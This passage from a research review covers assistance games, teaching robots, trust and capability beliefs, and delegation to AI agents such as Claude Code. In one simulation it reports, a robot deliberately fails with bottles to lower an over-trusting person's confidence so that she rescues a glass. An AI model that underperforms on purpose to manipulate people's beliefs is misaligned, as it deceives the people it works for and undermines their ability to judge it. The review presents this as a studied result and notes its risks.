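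The last two robots have the same capability but different policies. The one that assumes she acts as if alone still takes (0, 2) to mean that θ averages 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 on average, which is less than 80, so it makes 80 of each whatever she does, and she may as well make two of whichever item she prefers. This pair of policies is also stable, with an average total of 81.5, compared with 82.3 when she signals and the robot expects it. The person and robot can get stuck with the lower total, as with the two jobs at the dinner table.

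### Demonstrations that teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the original game to prove a theorem about learning from demonstrations. In some games, if the robot responds as well as possible to a person who acts as if alone, she can do better with that robot by acting differently. This is not true of every game. With the (40, 40) robot, for instance, she can do no better than act as if alone.

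They then looked for the same effect in a larger simulated task. The person steers the robot around a grid for the first half of the time while it learns. The robot then starts again from a random position and steers itself. Each feature of the grid is strongest at one point and fades with distance, and θ gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1. The robot uses a standard form of IRL and assumes throughout that the person is trying to maximise her reward.

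They compared an *expert demonstration*, which collects the most reward, with an *instructive demonstration*. The instructive path τ maximizes

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) lists how much of each feature the path collects, and φ_θ lists how much the robot would expect from a person with the true θ. The first term is the reward along the path. The second is a penalty for misleading the robot, and η sets its size. In one example with two areas of high reward, the expert goes straight to the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where that reward is but little else. The instructive path visits both areas.

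Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 500 values of θ and tested grids with 3 and 10 features. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: how much reward the robot lost through its mistaken estimate, how far its estimated rewards were from the true ones, and how far the behaviour implied by the estimate was from that implied by the true θ. On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which they take to mean that fewer features are easier to teach.

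Teaching also worked best when the robot expected some noise in the person's behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many values of θ predict the same path, so the person cannot show which of them is hers.

The teacher in this experiment was an algorithm that knew the robot's learning rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced human users to give instructive demonstrations too, but the simulation only shows that they would benefit from doing so.

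### Robots that expect to be taught

The robot in the grid task learned from teaching without expecting to be taught. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, studied a robot that expects it. Their person is *pedagogic*, meaning that she considers what the robot will learn from her actions. Their robot is *pragmatic*, meaning that it interprets her actions with this in mind. The term comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers why a speaker chose these words and not others.

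The person is still noisily rational, but the value of her action now depends on the robot's belief b as well:

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).

The robot uses this formula in Bayes' rule to update b. That makes the problem circular, because the value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and that interpretation depends on the action's value. A solution consists of a rule for her choices and a rule for the robot's updates that are consistent with each other.

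To interpret one action, the robot therefore needs to know what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this dependence on her whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a simulated kitchen. The person wants either a sandwich (one portion of meat and two of bread) or a soup (one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes). She and the robot can each prepare one portion per turn, and the robot begins by preparing the meat.

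A person who ignored the robot's uncertainty might start with bread whether she wanted soup or a sandwich, so the robot couldn't tell which she wanted. In the best joint plan, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing makes no progress on the sandwich, but it lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup.

Finding such plans is hard because a straightforward search has to consider every way her action could depend on θ. With four possible actions and six recipes, there are already 4⁶ = 4,096 rules for choosing her action in a single turn. Malik and colleagues noticed that any plan for the robot already specifies how it will reply to each of her actions. A computer can therefore work out her best action for each recipe directly and skip the other rules. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the time from about 395 to 0.11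 seconds. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory.

In simulation, the gains can be large. Fisac and colleagues computed how often a pair would cook the right one of four recipes. At β = 5, a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot succeed 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for a pair using ordinary IRL. At β = 1, her choices are so noisy that the figures are only 29 and 24 percent.

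This comparison changes the person and the robot together, so it can't show which of them matters more. Malik and colleagues changed them separately. When a noisily rational person taught, the pair succeeded 96 or 97 percent of the time with a robot that expected teaching. With a robot that expected her to act as if alone, they succeeded 97 percent of the time if it also expected perfect rationality, but only 75 percent if it expected noise. When she didn't teach, they succeeded 36 to 48 percent of the time, whatever the robot expected. In this kitchen, her teaching therefore helped with every robot. When she taught, having the robot expect it added more than 20 percentage points if the robot would otherwise have expected noise, but nothing if it would otherwise have expected perfect rationality.

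A robot that expects to be taught must also share a convention with the person about what her actions mean. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the blue object seems natural, but if the robot interprets blue as a request for the red object, she should press blue when she wants red. Both conventions are consistent, and the mathematics gives no basis for preferring one. People often settle on the more obvious convention, but the model does not include this tendency.

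### When the robot is wrong about whether she is teaching

A robot may not know whether a person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for the robot to assume wrongly that she is teaching or that she is not. A *literal* person acts directly on her preference, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A *pedagogic* person chooses actions that inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot ("pragmatic" in Fisac and colleagues' terms) assumes that she is teaching.

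In one of their examples, a person shows a robot whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 percent probability that the grass is allowed, then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to one third. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, reasoning that she would have taken the grass if it were allowed. If she was acting literally, the pedagogic robot may now be certain of something false. A literal robot watching a pedagogic person only ends up less sure than it could be.

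Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game with a common reward. From best to worst, the combinations are:

1. pedagogic robot and pedagogic person;
2. literal robot and pedagogic person;
3. literal robot and literal person;
4. pedagogic robot and literal person.

Some of these combinations may tie. The proof compares each combination with the next one in the list. The first is at least as good as the second because the pedagogic robot's policy is a best response to a pedagogic person. The second is at least as good as the third because a pedagogic person, by definition, does no worse with a literal robot than a literal person would. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot's policy is a best response to a literal person.

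The (80, 80) robot in the paperclip game shows how lopsided the risk can be. These are the average totals:

| | Robot expects signals | Robot assumes she acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| She signals | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| She acts as if alone | 69.0 | 81.5 |

She loses 0.3 by signalling to a robot that ignores her signals, so she doesn't quite fit Milli and Dragan's definition of a pedagogic person here. The worst combination is still the one they identify, where the robot expects signals and the person doesn't send them. A robot that expects signals gains 1.1 if she sends them and loses 12.5 if she doesn't, so it should expect them only if it is at least 92 percent sure that she is signalling.

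Milli and Dragan also tested their ranking on paths that 60 people had drawn through a grid for an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own path. The rest knew that another person would see their path and use it to act in a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus. This second group more often crossed several safe colours and looped over safe tiles, which earned nothing directly but showed that the tiles were safe.

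As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were not teaching. In theory it should have done best with people who were teaching, but it was slightly, though not significantly, less accurate than the literal robot. One reason may be that people who try to teach don't do so consistently. The pedagogic model fit only 70 percent of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They acknowledge that this accounts for only part of the shortfall.

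A mixture of the two models predicted people's paths much better than either did alone, but a robot that used the mixture inferred rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another yet lead to worse inferences. Much of a model's extra accuracy may concern details that are equally likely under every reward, which do not help the robot tell one reward from another.

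### Whether people teach robots

*Showing versus Doing* establishes that people can change their behaviour to inform someone. In another of its experiments, the model of teaching chooses paths that make clear which of several goals the walker is heading for. But Milli and Dragan's data come from people who knew they were teaching another person. They might expect less from a robot, or not know what it could learn.

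Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 people and two virtual robots in their kitchen task. They told each participant which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching. Each pair had two turns to complete a recipe, and the number of possible recipes ranged from two to five. People did only marginally better with the student robot across all the tasks (p = 0.08), and the difference was clear only with five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student.

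Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said that she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. These reports suggest that people teach readily, but the participants knew that both robots needed to learn, and most had a technical background. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary and doubt whether people would teach as well in longer tasks.

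People also have to learn to teach well. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), novices practised demonstrating a movement to a robot while an algorithm guided them. Training improved the robot's learning by 89 percent on the practised skill and by 70 percent on skills the novices had not practised. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) likewise found that people adapted their teaching to a robot better after an algorithm had guided them through suitable demonstrations than after an older method had. These results fit Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' expectation about experienced users better than the idea that anyone can teach well without practice.

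Not everyone who wants a robot to learn tries to show it something. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) identifies five strategies in people's decisions about how to teach a robot. Some people coach the robot step by step, while others change its surroundings, want to re-engineer it, deliberately leave it to explore alone, or only supervise because they think it has already mastered the task. When someone steps back for either of the last two reasons, a robot that expects teaching may mistake her inaction for a signal.

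Designers can fit a model to what people actually do rather than assume that people teach. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in Minecraft, half the time alone and half the time with an experienced human assistant. They used the recordings to build models of a human player and trained their software assistant to respond as well as possible to a fixed model. Models that maximized reward, exactly or noisily, predicted people's actions poorly and led to the least helpful assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recordings with planning.

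The recordings give only weak evidence that people act differently with an assistant. A model trained to imitate people building with the assistant predicted those sessions slightly better than one trained on people building alone, but a model trained on both kinds of session predicted them best.

Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people build the same house alone, with the researchers' assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the researchers' assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. The study supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show whether participants were teaching the assistant.

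In some later assistance games, a person can tell the assistant what she wants in conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also gives its assistant a fixed model of the user, and tests it on users simulated by a language model. The simulated user differs from the one in the assistant's model to make the test more realistic. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) recruits people as users for a shopping task to check its simulated user against real ones.

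In the Minecraft study, participants were most impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The assistant could learn from such a correction whether or not the player was thinking about teaching it. She has good reason to break a wrong block anyway, because doing so earns one point even if the assistant isn't watching.

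## What the robot can do and what the person believes it can do

People usually have to act on what they expect their partner to do, unlike the player who breaks a wrong block after seeing what the assistant did. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the person knows the robot's true policy, but a real person has only an estimate of it. That estimate depends on her *believed capability*, meaning what she thinks the robot can do. If π̂ᴿ is the policy she expects, the value she puts on an action is Q(s, aᴴ; θ, π̂ᴿ). The robot's true capability does not appear in this formula, so it can influence her choice only through what she has seen or heard of it.

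### One preference, four cases

In Chen and colleagues' task, the team gains 3 if the robot succeeds with the wine glass and loses 9 if it fails. Here, a strong robot succeeds nine times in ten and a weak one seven times in ten. The person may be right or wrong about which one she is working with.

| Robot | She believes it is | Leaving the glass seems worth | Chance that she takes it at β = 1 | Average team reward |
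|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | strong | 1.8 | 14% | 1.54 |
| Strong | weak | −0.6 | 65% | 0.64 |
| Weak | weak | −0.6 | 65% | −0.21 |
| Weak | strong | 1.8 | 14% | −0.51 |

Her penalty for a broken glass is 9 in every row. Her behaviour depends on how strong she believes the robot is (second column), not on its true strength (first column), so she treats the two robots alike if she believes the same of both. The true strength affects only what happens afterwards. If she underestimates the strong robot, the team loses much of its help, and if she overestimates the weak one, more glasses break.

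If b is the success rate she expects from the robot, leaving the glass seems worth 3b − 9(1 − b) to her, which is positive when b is above 0.75. If the glass were an heirloom and breaking it were worth −33 to her instead of −9, b would have to be above about 0.92. Whether she leaves the glass therefore depends on whether b is above a threshold set by her preferences.

### What people expect of a robot

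People often judge what a robot can do before they have seen it do anything. Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015), in *Perceived Robot Capability*, point out that most people know robots mainly from science fiction and popular culture. They asked participants to watch videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal, then rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it could do each of 14 household jobs, such as laundry or taking out the trash.

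In one study, the robot received an average rating of 3.66 when it took 2.3 minutes and 4.00 when it took half as long. Participants noticed the difference in speed, but some said it did not affect whether the robot could do other jobs, which seems reasonable. The study was small, and its reported test does not match either the 20 people recruited or the 14 who remained, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

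In another study, by Cha and colleagues, the robot sometimes made small talk with a man washing dishes, asking whether he had watched a basketball game. This raised people's ratings of its physical abilities, although talking doesn't make a robot physically more capable. The study measured opinions, not behaviour. If those opinions also affect behaviour, a person may leave more glasses to a talkative robot than to a silent one with the same gripper.

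### The bin and the bottle

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) tested what people do when they don't know a robot's limits. A person and a robot arm clear a table three times, each time trying to get as many objects as possible into bins. The person can put blue cups in a blue bin, move any of the bins, or empty either of two water bottles. The robot can stay idle, pick up the nearer bottle, or pick up both, and it puts bottles in a red bin.

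The robot has two limitations. It doesn't know where a green bin is, so when it reaches for a bottle it may push this bin into the blue one beside it and knock the blue bin off the table, along with the cups. It also cannot lift the farther bottle when the bottle is full, because the load exceeds what its motors can bear, and it stops moving if it tries. These are the payoffs for the combinations that matter:

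| Robot's action | She clears the cups | She also moves the bin | She also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the robot tries to get the nearer bottle and the person has only cleared the cups, the cups end up on the floor and the bottle is the only object in a bin. If she has moved the bin, the two cups count too. If the robot tries to get both bottles, the team scores nothing unless she has emptied the heavy one.

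Nikolaidis and colleagues give the person a payoff table of her own, which may be wrong. The robot moves first, which selects a row, and she then chooses the action with the highest payoff in that row of her table. At the start, she believes that clearing the cups is the best reply to any robot action. After each round, she learns the true payoffs of the row she has just seen with probability α, and otherwise learns nothing. They call this *partial adaptation* and compare it with *complete adaptation*, in which she learns the whole table with probability α after a single round.

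The two assumptions lead to different plans for the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues set α at 0.9 because they expected most participants to learn quickly. Under partial adaptation, the robot's best plan is to go for both bottles every time. It can expect 0 in the first round, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second, and 3.96 in the third, when she has had two chances to learn. The total is 7.56, compared with 6.78 for going for the nearer bottle every time.

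A robot that assumes complete adaptation starts with the nearer bottle, which earns 1 immediately and, it assumes, teaches her just as much. It then goes for both bottles and expects a total of 8.56. But if she learns only the row she has seen, she won't know in the second round that she should empty the heavy bottle, and the team earns 1, 0 and 3.6, for a total of 4.6.

Sixty people from a university campus each worked with one version of the robot. In some versions, the experimenter asked participants after each round what they would do if the robot acted the same way again, and entered into the program whether they had learned. Teams with the partial-adaptation robot earned 42 percent more than teams with the complete-adaptation robot when the experimenter didn't ask this question, and 52 percent more when he did.

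Most of the difference came from the second round. Ten participants had seen one of the robot's limitations, when it went for the nearer bottle, and did not answer the experimenter's question. Six of them failed to infer that it also couldn't lift the other bottle, and left that bottle full. Among participants whose robot had already failed with the heavy bottle, 73 percent emptied it in the second round, compared with 90 percent in the model. By the third round, everyone had learned to empty it.

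The experimenter told these participants when the robot had failed and that its motors had exceeded their torque limits, and explained how torque depends on distance and force. People who had only seen the arm stop might have taken longer to work out why. Nikolaidis and colleagues also expect α to differ between tasks and between groups of people.

They also prove a result for robots that can observe what the person has learned. Once she has learned a row, the robot should keep playing the best row she knows, even if an unlearned row would give a higher reward. If teaching her the better row were worthwhile now, it would have been more worthwhile a round earlier, when she and the robot had more time to benefit. A robot that plans this way teaches first, so an observer sees her act on her least accurate beliefs in the opening rounds.

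### What a full bottle reveals

Everyone in the experiment was told to get as many objects as possible into the bins. The six people who left the bottle full therefore did not know what the robot could do, rather than being indifferent to the result.

An observer who overlooked this could badly misjudge her preferences. Suppose the robot is about to pick up both bottles, she has already moved the bin, and she only has to decide whether to empty the heavy bottle. The observer thinks it equally likely that she values each object at 1 or that she doesn't care about the objects. If he assumes that she knows the payoffs, then for someone who cares, he compares 4 for emptying the bottle with 0 for leaving it full. At β = 1, that person would leave it full less than 2 percent of the time, and someone who doesn't care would do so half the time. When she leaves it full, his probability that she doesn't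 care rises from 50 to 97 percent.

Now suppose he realizes that she thinks the robot can lift a full bottle. She then expects 4 whether she empties it or not, so even if she cares, she will leave it full half the time. His probability stays at 50 percent, because he can't learn anything about what she wants from her choice.

Emptying the bottle can be equally uninformative. Of the four people who emptied it in that second round, two said they did so because there was enough time. Three of 11 participants in another condition gave the same reason for emptying it in the first round, before the robot had shown that it needed the bottle to be empty. They acted as an expert on the robot would have, without knowing about its limitation.

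The notation can hide the difference between what the person wants and what she believes. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), an overview of their group's work, describes this model as one in which the human's reward function changes. In the terms used here, her preference for full bins stays the same while her belief about which actions fill them changes. Her payoff table combines preference and belief, so an observer who recovered the table from her behaviour would still have to separate them.

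### Trust as a summary of experience

Chen and colleagues treat a person's trust in a robot she works with as a compact summary of its past successes and failures. They assume that she doesn't expect the robot to deceive her, so her trust depends mainly on how capable she thinks it is, whereas trust between people also involves honesty and goodwill.

They measure trust, t, with a questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7. The person's belief that the robot will succeed with a particular object is

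b = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wt + d))),

where w and d are numbers fitted separately for each kind of object. She then makes a noisily rational choice between letting the robot carry on and stepping in. Because w and d vary with the object, the same level of trust can go with different beliefs about a bottle and a glass.

The stakes also vary by object. A plastic bottle earns 1 if the robot clears it, and nothing is lost if the robot drops it. A can of fish earns 2 if cleared but loses 4 if it spills. She should therefore let the robot take a bottle if it has any chance of success, the can only if she expects it to succeed more than two times in three, and the glass only if she expects it to succeed more than three times in four. This means she can let the robot take the bottles and then stop it at the glass without any change in her trust.

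Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in, and reported their trust after each object. Trust generally rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and the fall was larger when trust had been high. When participants stepped in, trust stayed about the same or dropped slightly. The model predicted their choices a little better than one with fixed beliefs, but it also has more adjustable parameters, so the better fit alone is weak evidence for it.

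A person who believes the robot is weak tends to keep believing it if she steps in, because when she takes the glass herself she never sees whether the robot could have carried it. If she wrongly thinks the robot is strong, she leaves the glass to it and will sooner or later see one break. People therefore tend to correct overestimates of the robot after some breakages, but they can underestimate it indefinitely. An observer who sees her take the glass every evening for a year may have no more evidence that she treasures it than after the first evening.

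The robot can break this pattern by starting with something she will let it do. Suppose she thinks its success rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, whatever it picks up. Her estimate is then 0.7, and at β = 1 she takes the glass 65 percent of the time. If the robot first clears three bottles without dropping any, the probability she assigns to the higher rate rises to 85 percent, her estimate rises to 0.84, and she takes the glass only 25 percent of the time.

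Chen and colleagues tested this strategy with 201 people online and 20 people beside a real robot. One version of the robot planned with the trust model, so it cleared the bottles first and the glass last. The other ignored changes in trust and started with the glass, the most valuable object. Online, participants stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass when the robot started with the bottles. With the real robot, nobody stepped in for the can, and participants stepped in 71 percent less often for the glass.

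This is good evidence that beliefs themselves affect behaviour. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, and the robot always succeeded when participants let it try, so neither preference nor capability can explain the difference. The trust ratings support this less clearly, because average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the conditions. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so a participant who saw the robot succeed with the glass at the start gained a lot of trust, which offset the interventions of others.

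### Robots that reveal their limits

A person can trust a robot too much. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues made the robot fail with the glass nine times in ten, so the expected reward for leaving the glass to it was 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8. They also allowed it to fail on purpose and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The best plan was to reach for the can first as a test. If the simulated person let it carry on, the robot inferred that she trusted it too much and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that she would be more likely to rescue the glass. This plan lost an average of 1.36, while a plan that tried to maximize trust lost 1.65. Chen and colleagues did not try deliberate failure with real people, who, if they found out, might stop assuming that the robot won't deceive them.

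A robot can also communicate its limits without dropping anything. In *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), each person worked with a robot to collect the items on a shopping list that only the person could see. The robot couldn't pick up small sweets, and the person couldn't pick up a corrosive cleaning agent. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, with marks visible only under ultraviolet light. The person had a 50 percent chance of picking a good cup, and the robot had an 80 percent chance. The robot could hover over the sweets to show that it couldn't take them, and the person had a similar signal.

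The robot's model estimates what the person can do and tracks what she believes the robot can do, keeping both separate from the shopping list. Each belief is a count of successes and failures. If her count for the robot's handling of cups starts at one success and one failure, she expects it to succeed half the time. After three more successes, she expects it to succeed four times in five. The robot earns a reward for finishing the list and a bonus when her belief is close to the truth, which gives it a reason to show her what it can do.

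Inferring what the person wants requires accounting for what she can do and what she believes the robot can do. She may never reach for the cleaning agent because she can't pick it up, even though it is on her list. If she always reaches for the sweets, she may simply have learned that the robot can't.

Lee and colleagues recruited 28 people for five rounds each and analysed data from 24. Half of the original group worked with the new robot and half with one that inferred the list but had no model of capability. Teams with the new robot earned significantly more over the last three rounds. After each round, participants also said whether the robot was better or worse than they were at picking each item, and with the new robot their answers became more accurate. These answers are more direct evidence of belief than actions are. The comparison doesn't show how much the teaching bonus contributed,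 because the new robot also had a better model of the person.

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 people steering a robot arm with hand gestures. They trained a neural network to estimate how each person's beliefs about the arm changed, without assuming in advance how people learn from what they see. The training did assume that people are noisily rational given their current beliefs.

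A second group of ten people steered an arm that drifted to one side. In one condition, the robot adjusted their commands to teach them about the drift, at first by exaggerating it. Participants steered significantly closer to the best possible commands in this condition than when they learned unaided. Tian and colleagues did not directly measure participants' beliefs and used steering as a substitute, so the improvement could partly reflect better hand control. All the participants had technical backgrounds.

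The same method can also represent a change of preference, which shows how easily preferences and beliefs are confused. In one simulation, a person steers an object towards a tray without noticing that it is full, and the robot guides her to an empty one. Tian and colleagues model this as a change in what she wants. They add that her reward could stay constant while her subgoals change. In that case, a stated wish for the full tray would rest on the mistaken belief that it has space.

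### Adapting to an unseen model

Software makes it easier to change a partner's capability without changing anything the person can see. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image-generating model. Each participant had at least ten attempts at one of 15 pictures. They received $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. The experiment took place in December 2023, and the analysis covers 1,893 people.

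Participants with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer on average, and the gap widened over the ten attempts. They were also more likely to refine an earlier prompt than to start again. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the text in both groups, so the extra words weren't padding. The two groups had the same aim and incentives, but they gave different amounts of detail because of what the model did with their instructions. An observer who used prompt length to judge how much participants cared about the picture would have wrongly concluded that the DALL-E 3 group cared more.

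Jahani and colleagues then separated the effect of the better model from the effect of the changed prompts. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced about half of the total improvement in similarity to the target. The other half came from the prompts people wrote while using DALL-E 3. When the researchers ran those prompts through DALL-E 2, the images were no closer to the target than the images from the prompts written for DALL-E 2. The additional detail was useful only with a model that could follow it, so people using the older model lost little by leaving it out.

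A better partner doesn't always make more effort worthwhile. Jahani and colleagues write the quality of the image as 1 − exp(−csx), where c is the model's capability, s the person's skill and x her effort. If each unit of effort costs k, her best effort is

x = ln(cs/k) / (cs).

They say that her best effort rises with c, but by the formula it does so only while cs is below about 2.7k. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, her best effort is 2.7 at c = 0.15, 3.7 at c = 0.3 and 2.4 at c = 0.9. When the model is somewhat better, she gains more by describing the picture more fully, but a much better model gets close to the picture she wants with less description, just as the robot in the lifting task left less for the woman to lift.

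In the other version of DALL-E 3, a language model rewrote each prompt before the image model received it, without participants knowing. This rewriting removed 58 percent of the advantage over DALL-E 2, often because it added unnecessary details or changed the meaning. The image model was equally capable in both versions, but the policy of the whole system was different. The rewritten prompts would also mislead an observer about what people wanted, since some of the details came from the language model.

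### Capability and practice

People's behaviour changes as they get used to a partner, even one that stays the same, because practice can both improve their own skill and correct their beliefs about what the partner does. In the image experiment, both groups made about the same number of attempts, so practice alone cannot explain why one wrote longer prompts. The widening gap suggests that participants learned about their model. But Jahani and colleagues didn't ask participants what they believed, and they may have repeated whatever worked without forming any opinion of the model.

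Outside experiments, capability and practice usually change together. Anthropic has studied how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions. A summary by jc-aiwiki puts the figure above 40 percent for people with at least 750 sessions. It also reports that the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5 percent among people with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users.

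People who check less also interrupt more. If they let the agent run without approving each action, they can't stop a mistake by refusing permission, so they have to step in once it is under way. With experience, they may also learn which mistakes to watch for. A more accurate belief about the agent can therefore lead a person to check less and interrupt more, even if they care about the code as much as before.

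Capability alone doesn't seem to explain why AI agents' longest uninterrupted runs have grown. According to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, they went from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and the increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this to mean that better models aren't the only cause. Better models could still have contributed without causing visible jumps if people switched to them at different times or the surrounding software improved gradually.

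More delegation doesn't necessarily mean more trust. The agent asked for approval of every action by default, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that some users may just have changed this setting to suit themselves as they became familiar with the product. People may also tire of being asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Someone who clicks "yes" without reading reveals little about what they believe the agent can do. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the agent, and may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Auto mode is now the default on several subscription plans, so a new user who never changes the setting will appear to have chosen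 to delegate.

A person may know exactly what a robot can do and still not let it do the job. *Effects of Robot Capability on User Acceptance* (Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports a pilot study in which people found a more capable robot only slightly more acceptable than a less capable one. Some participants trusted the robot but preferred to do the task themselves.

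## Preferences about outcomes and preferences about who does what

Someone who trusts a robot and still turns down its help has a *role preference*, a preference about who does which part of the task. She may care about the result as much as someone who hands the job over. An observer who only sees her doing the job can't tell whether she wants to do it herself or just wants it done well.

### Why she washes the glasses

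Suppose the woman in the dinner table example always washes the glasses herself and leaves the rest to the robot. As when she carried the glasses to the kitchen, she may value them, distrust the robot or enjoy the job. She may also do it out of habit, because she washed them on the first evening, the robot planned around her, and neither has tried anything else since.

Valuing the glasses and distrusting the robot explain little separately. By the earlier rule for dividing jobs, and leaving the other jobs aside, washing the glasses herself is better by v(h − b), where v is their value to her, h her chance of success and b the robot's chance as she sees it. This is zero if she doesn't care about the glasses or thinks the robot is as good as she is. If she has a role preference worth k to her, the advantage of washing them herself becomes

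v(h − b) + k.

Suppose two women both value the glasses at 10 and succeed 95 percent of the time. The wary one thinks the robot would succeed only 70 percent of the time and doesn't mind who does the washing, so her advantage is 10 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 2.5. The other thinks the robot is as good as she is but enjoys the job, with k = 2.5. At β = 1, both wash the glasses 92 percent of the time, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from these choices, however many they saw.

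### Imagining a perfect robot

We can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the woman would still do the job if she knew the robot was perfect at it. Then b = 1 and v(h − b) cannot be above zero, so only a role preference can give her a reason to do the job herself. The wary woman's advantage falls to −0.5, and she washes the glasses 38 percent of the time, while the other woman's falls only to 2, and she still washes them 88 percent of the time.

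"Perfect" has to cover everything she minds about the robot's work, including how slow or noisy it is. The other jobs also matter, because if she drops half the plates she carries, she may do best to take the glasses even when the robot never breaks a glass. The question should therefore be about a robot that could do the glasses in addition to all the other jobs.

If she washes the glasses out of habit, the answer depends on whether anyone asks her. She may say at once that the robot can have the job, but if nobody asks, she may go on washing for months after learning that the robot is perfect. She may even have to, because a robot that plans around her never reaches for the glasses. The imagined robot must therefore be ready to take over as well as able to.

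### Pride, fairness, skill and answerability

A woman who takes pride in spotless glasses will usually keep washing them beside a perfect robot, so the test counts her pride as a role preference. But if her pride depends on the job being difficult, she may lose interest when any robot can do it flawlessly. The test then misses a role preference she had, because imagining the perfect robot has changed k as well as b.

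Fairness concerns the whole division of work, so someone who wants to do her share may happily give up the glasses and pick up a towel instead. The people who took the longer half of the route in Török and colleagues' ball-dragging task may have wanted something similar. Detecting such a preference requires asking whether the person would let a perfect robot do everything.

People also keep doing a job so that they can still do it when the robot breaks down. This reason is about future results, because it disappears if we imagine a robot that never breaks down. A person who wants to remain able to bake bread, whether or not anyone needs her to, would keep baking even with such a robot.

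Being answerable for the result can lead to either kind of preference. If she borrowed the glasses from a neighbour and washes them herself only because she would have to explain a breakage, a perfect robot removes her reason. But a manager who approves loans may have to answer for each decision even when it is right. She might let software do the analysis and keep the approval for herself, so one has to apply the test to each part of her job separately. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about handing everyday and work tasks to AI agents. In their written answers, participants often favoured letting the AI do much of a task while they stayed involved, checked the work or had the final say.

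Some motives for keeping a task persist even if the robot improves, though they have little to do with the work. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) has workers rate whether giving up a task could reduce their influence or visibility. A better robot makes that worry worse, but a worker might hand over the task if her position were safe.

### Which tasks workers want to keep

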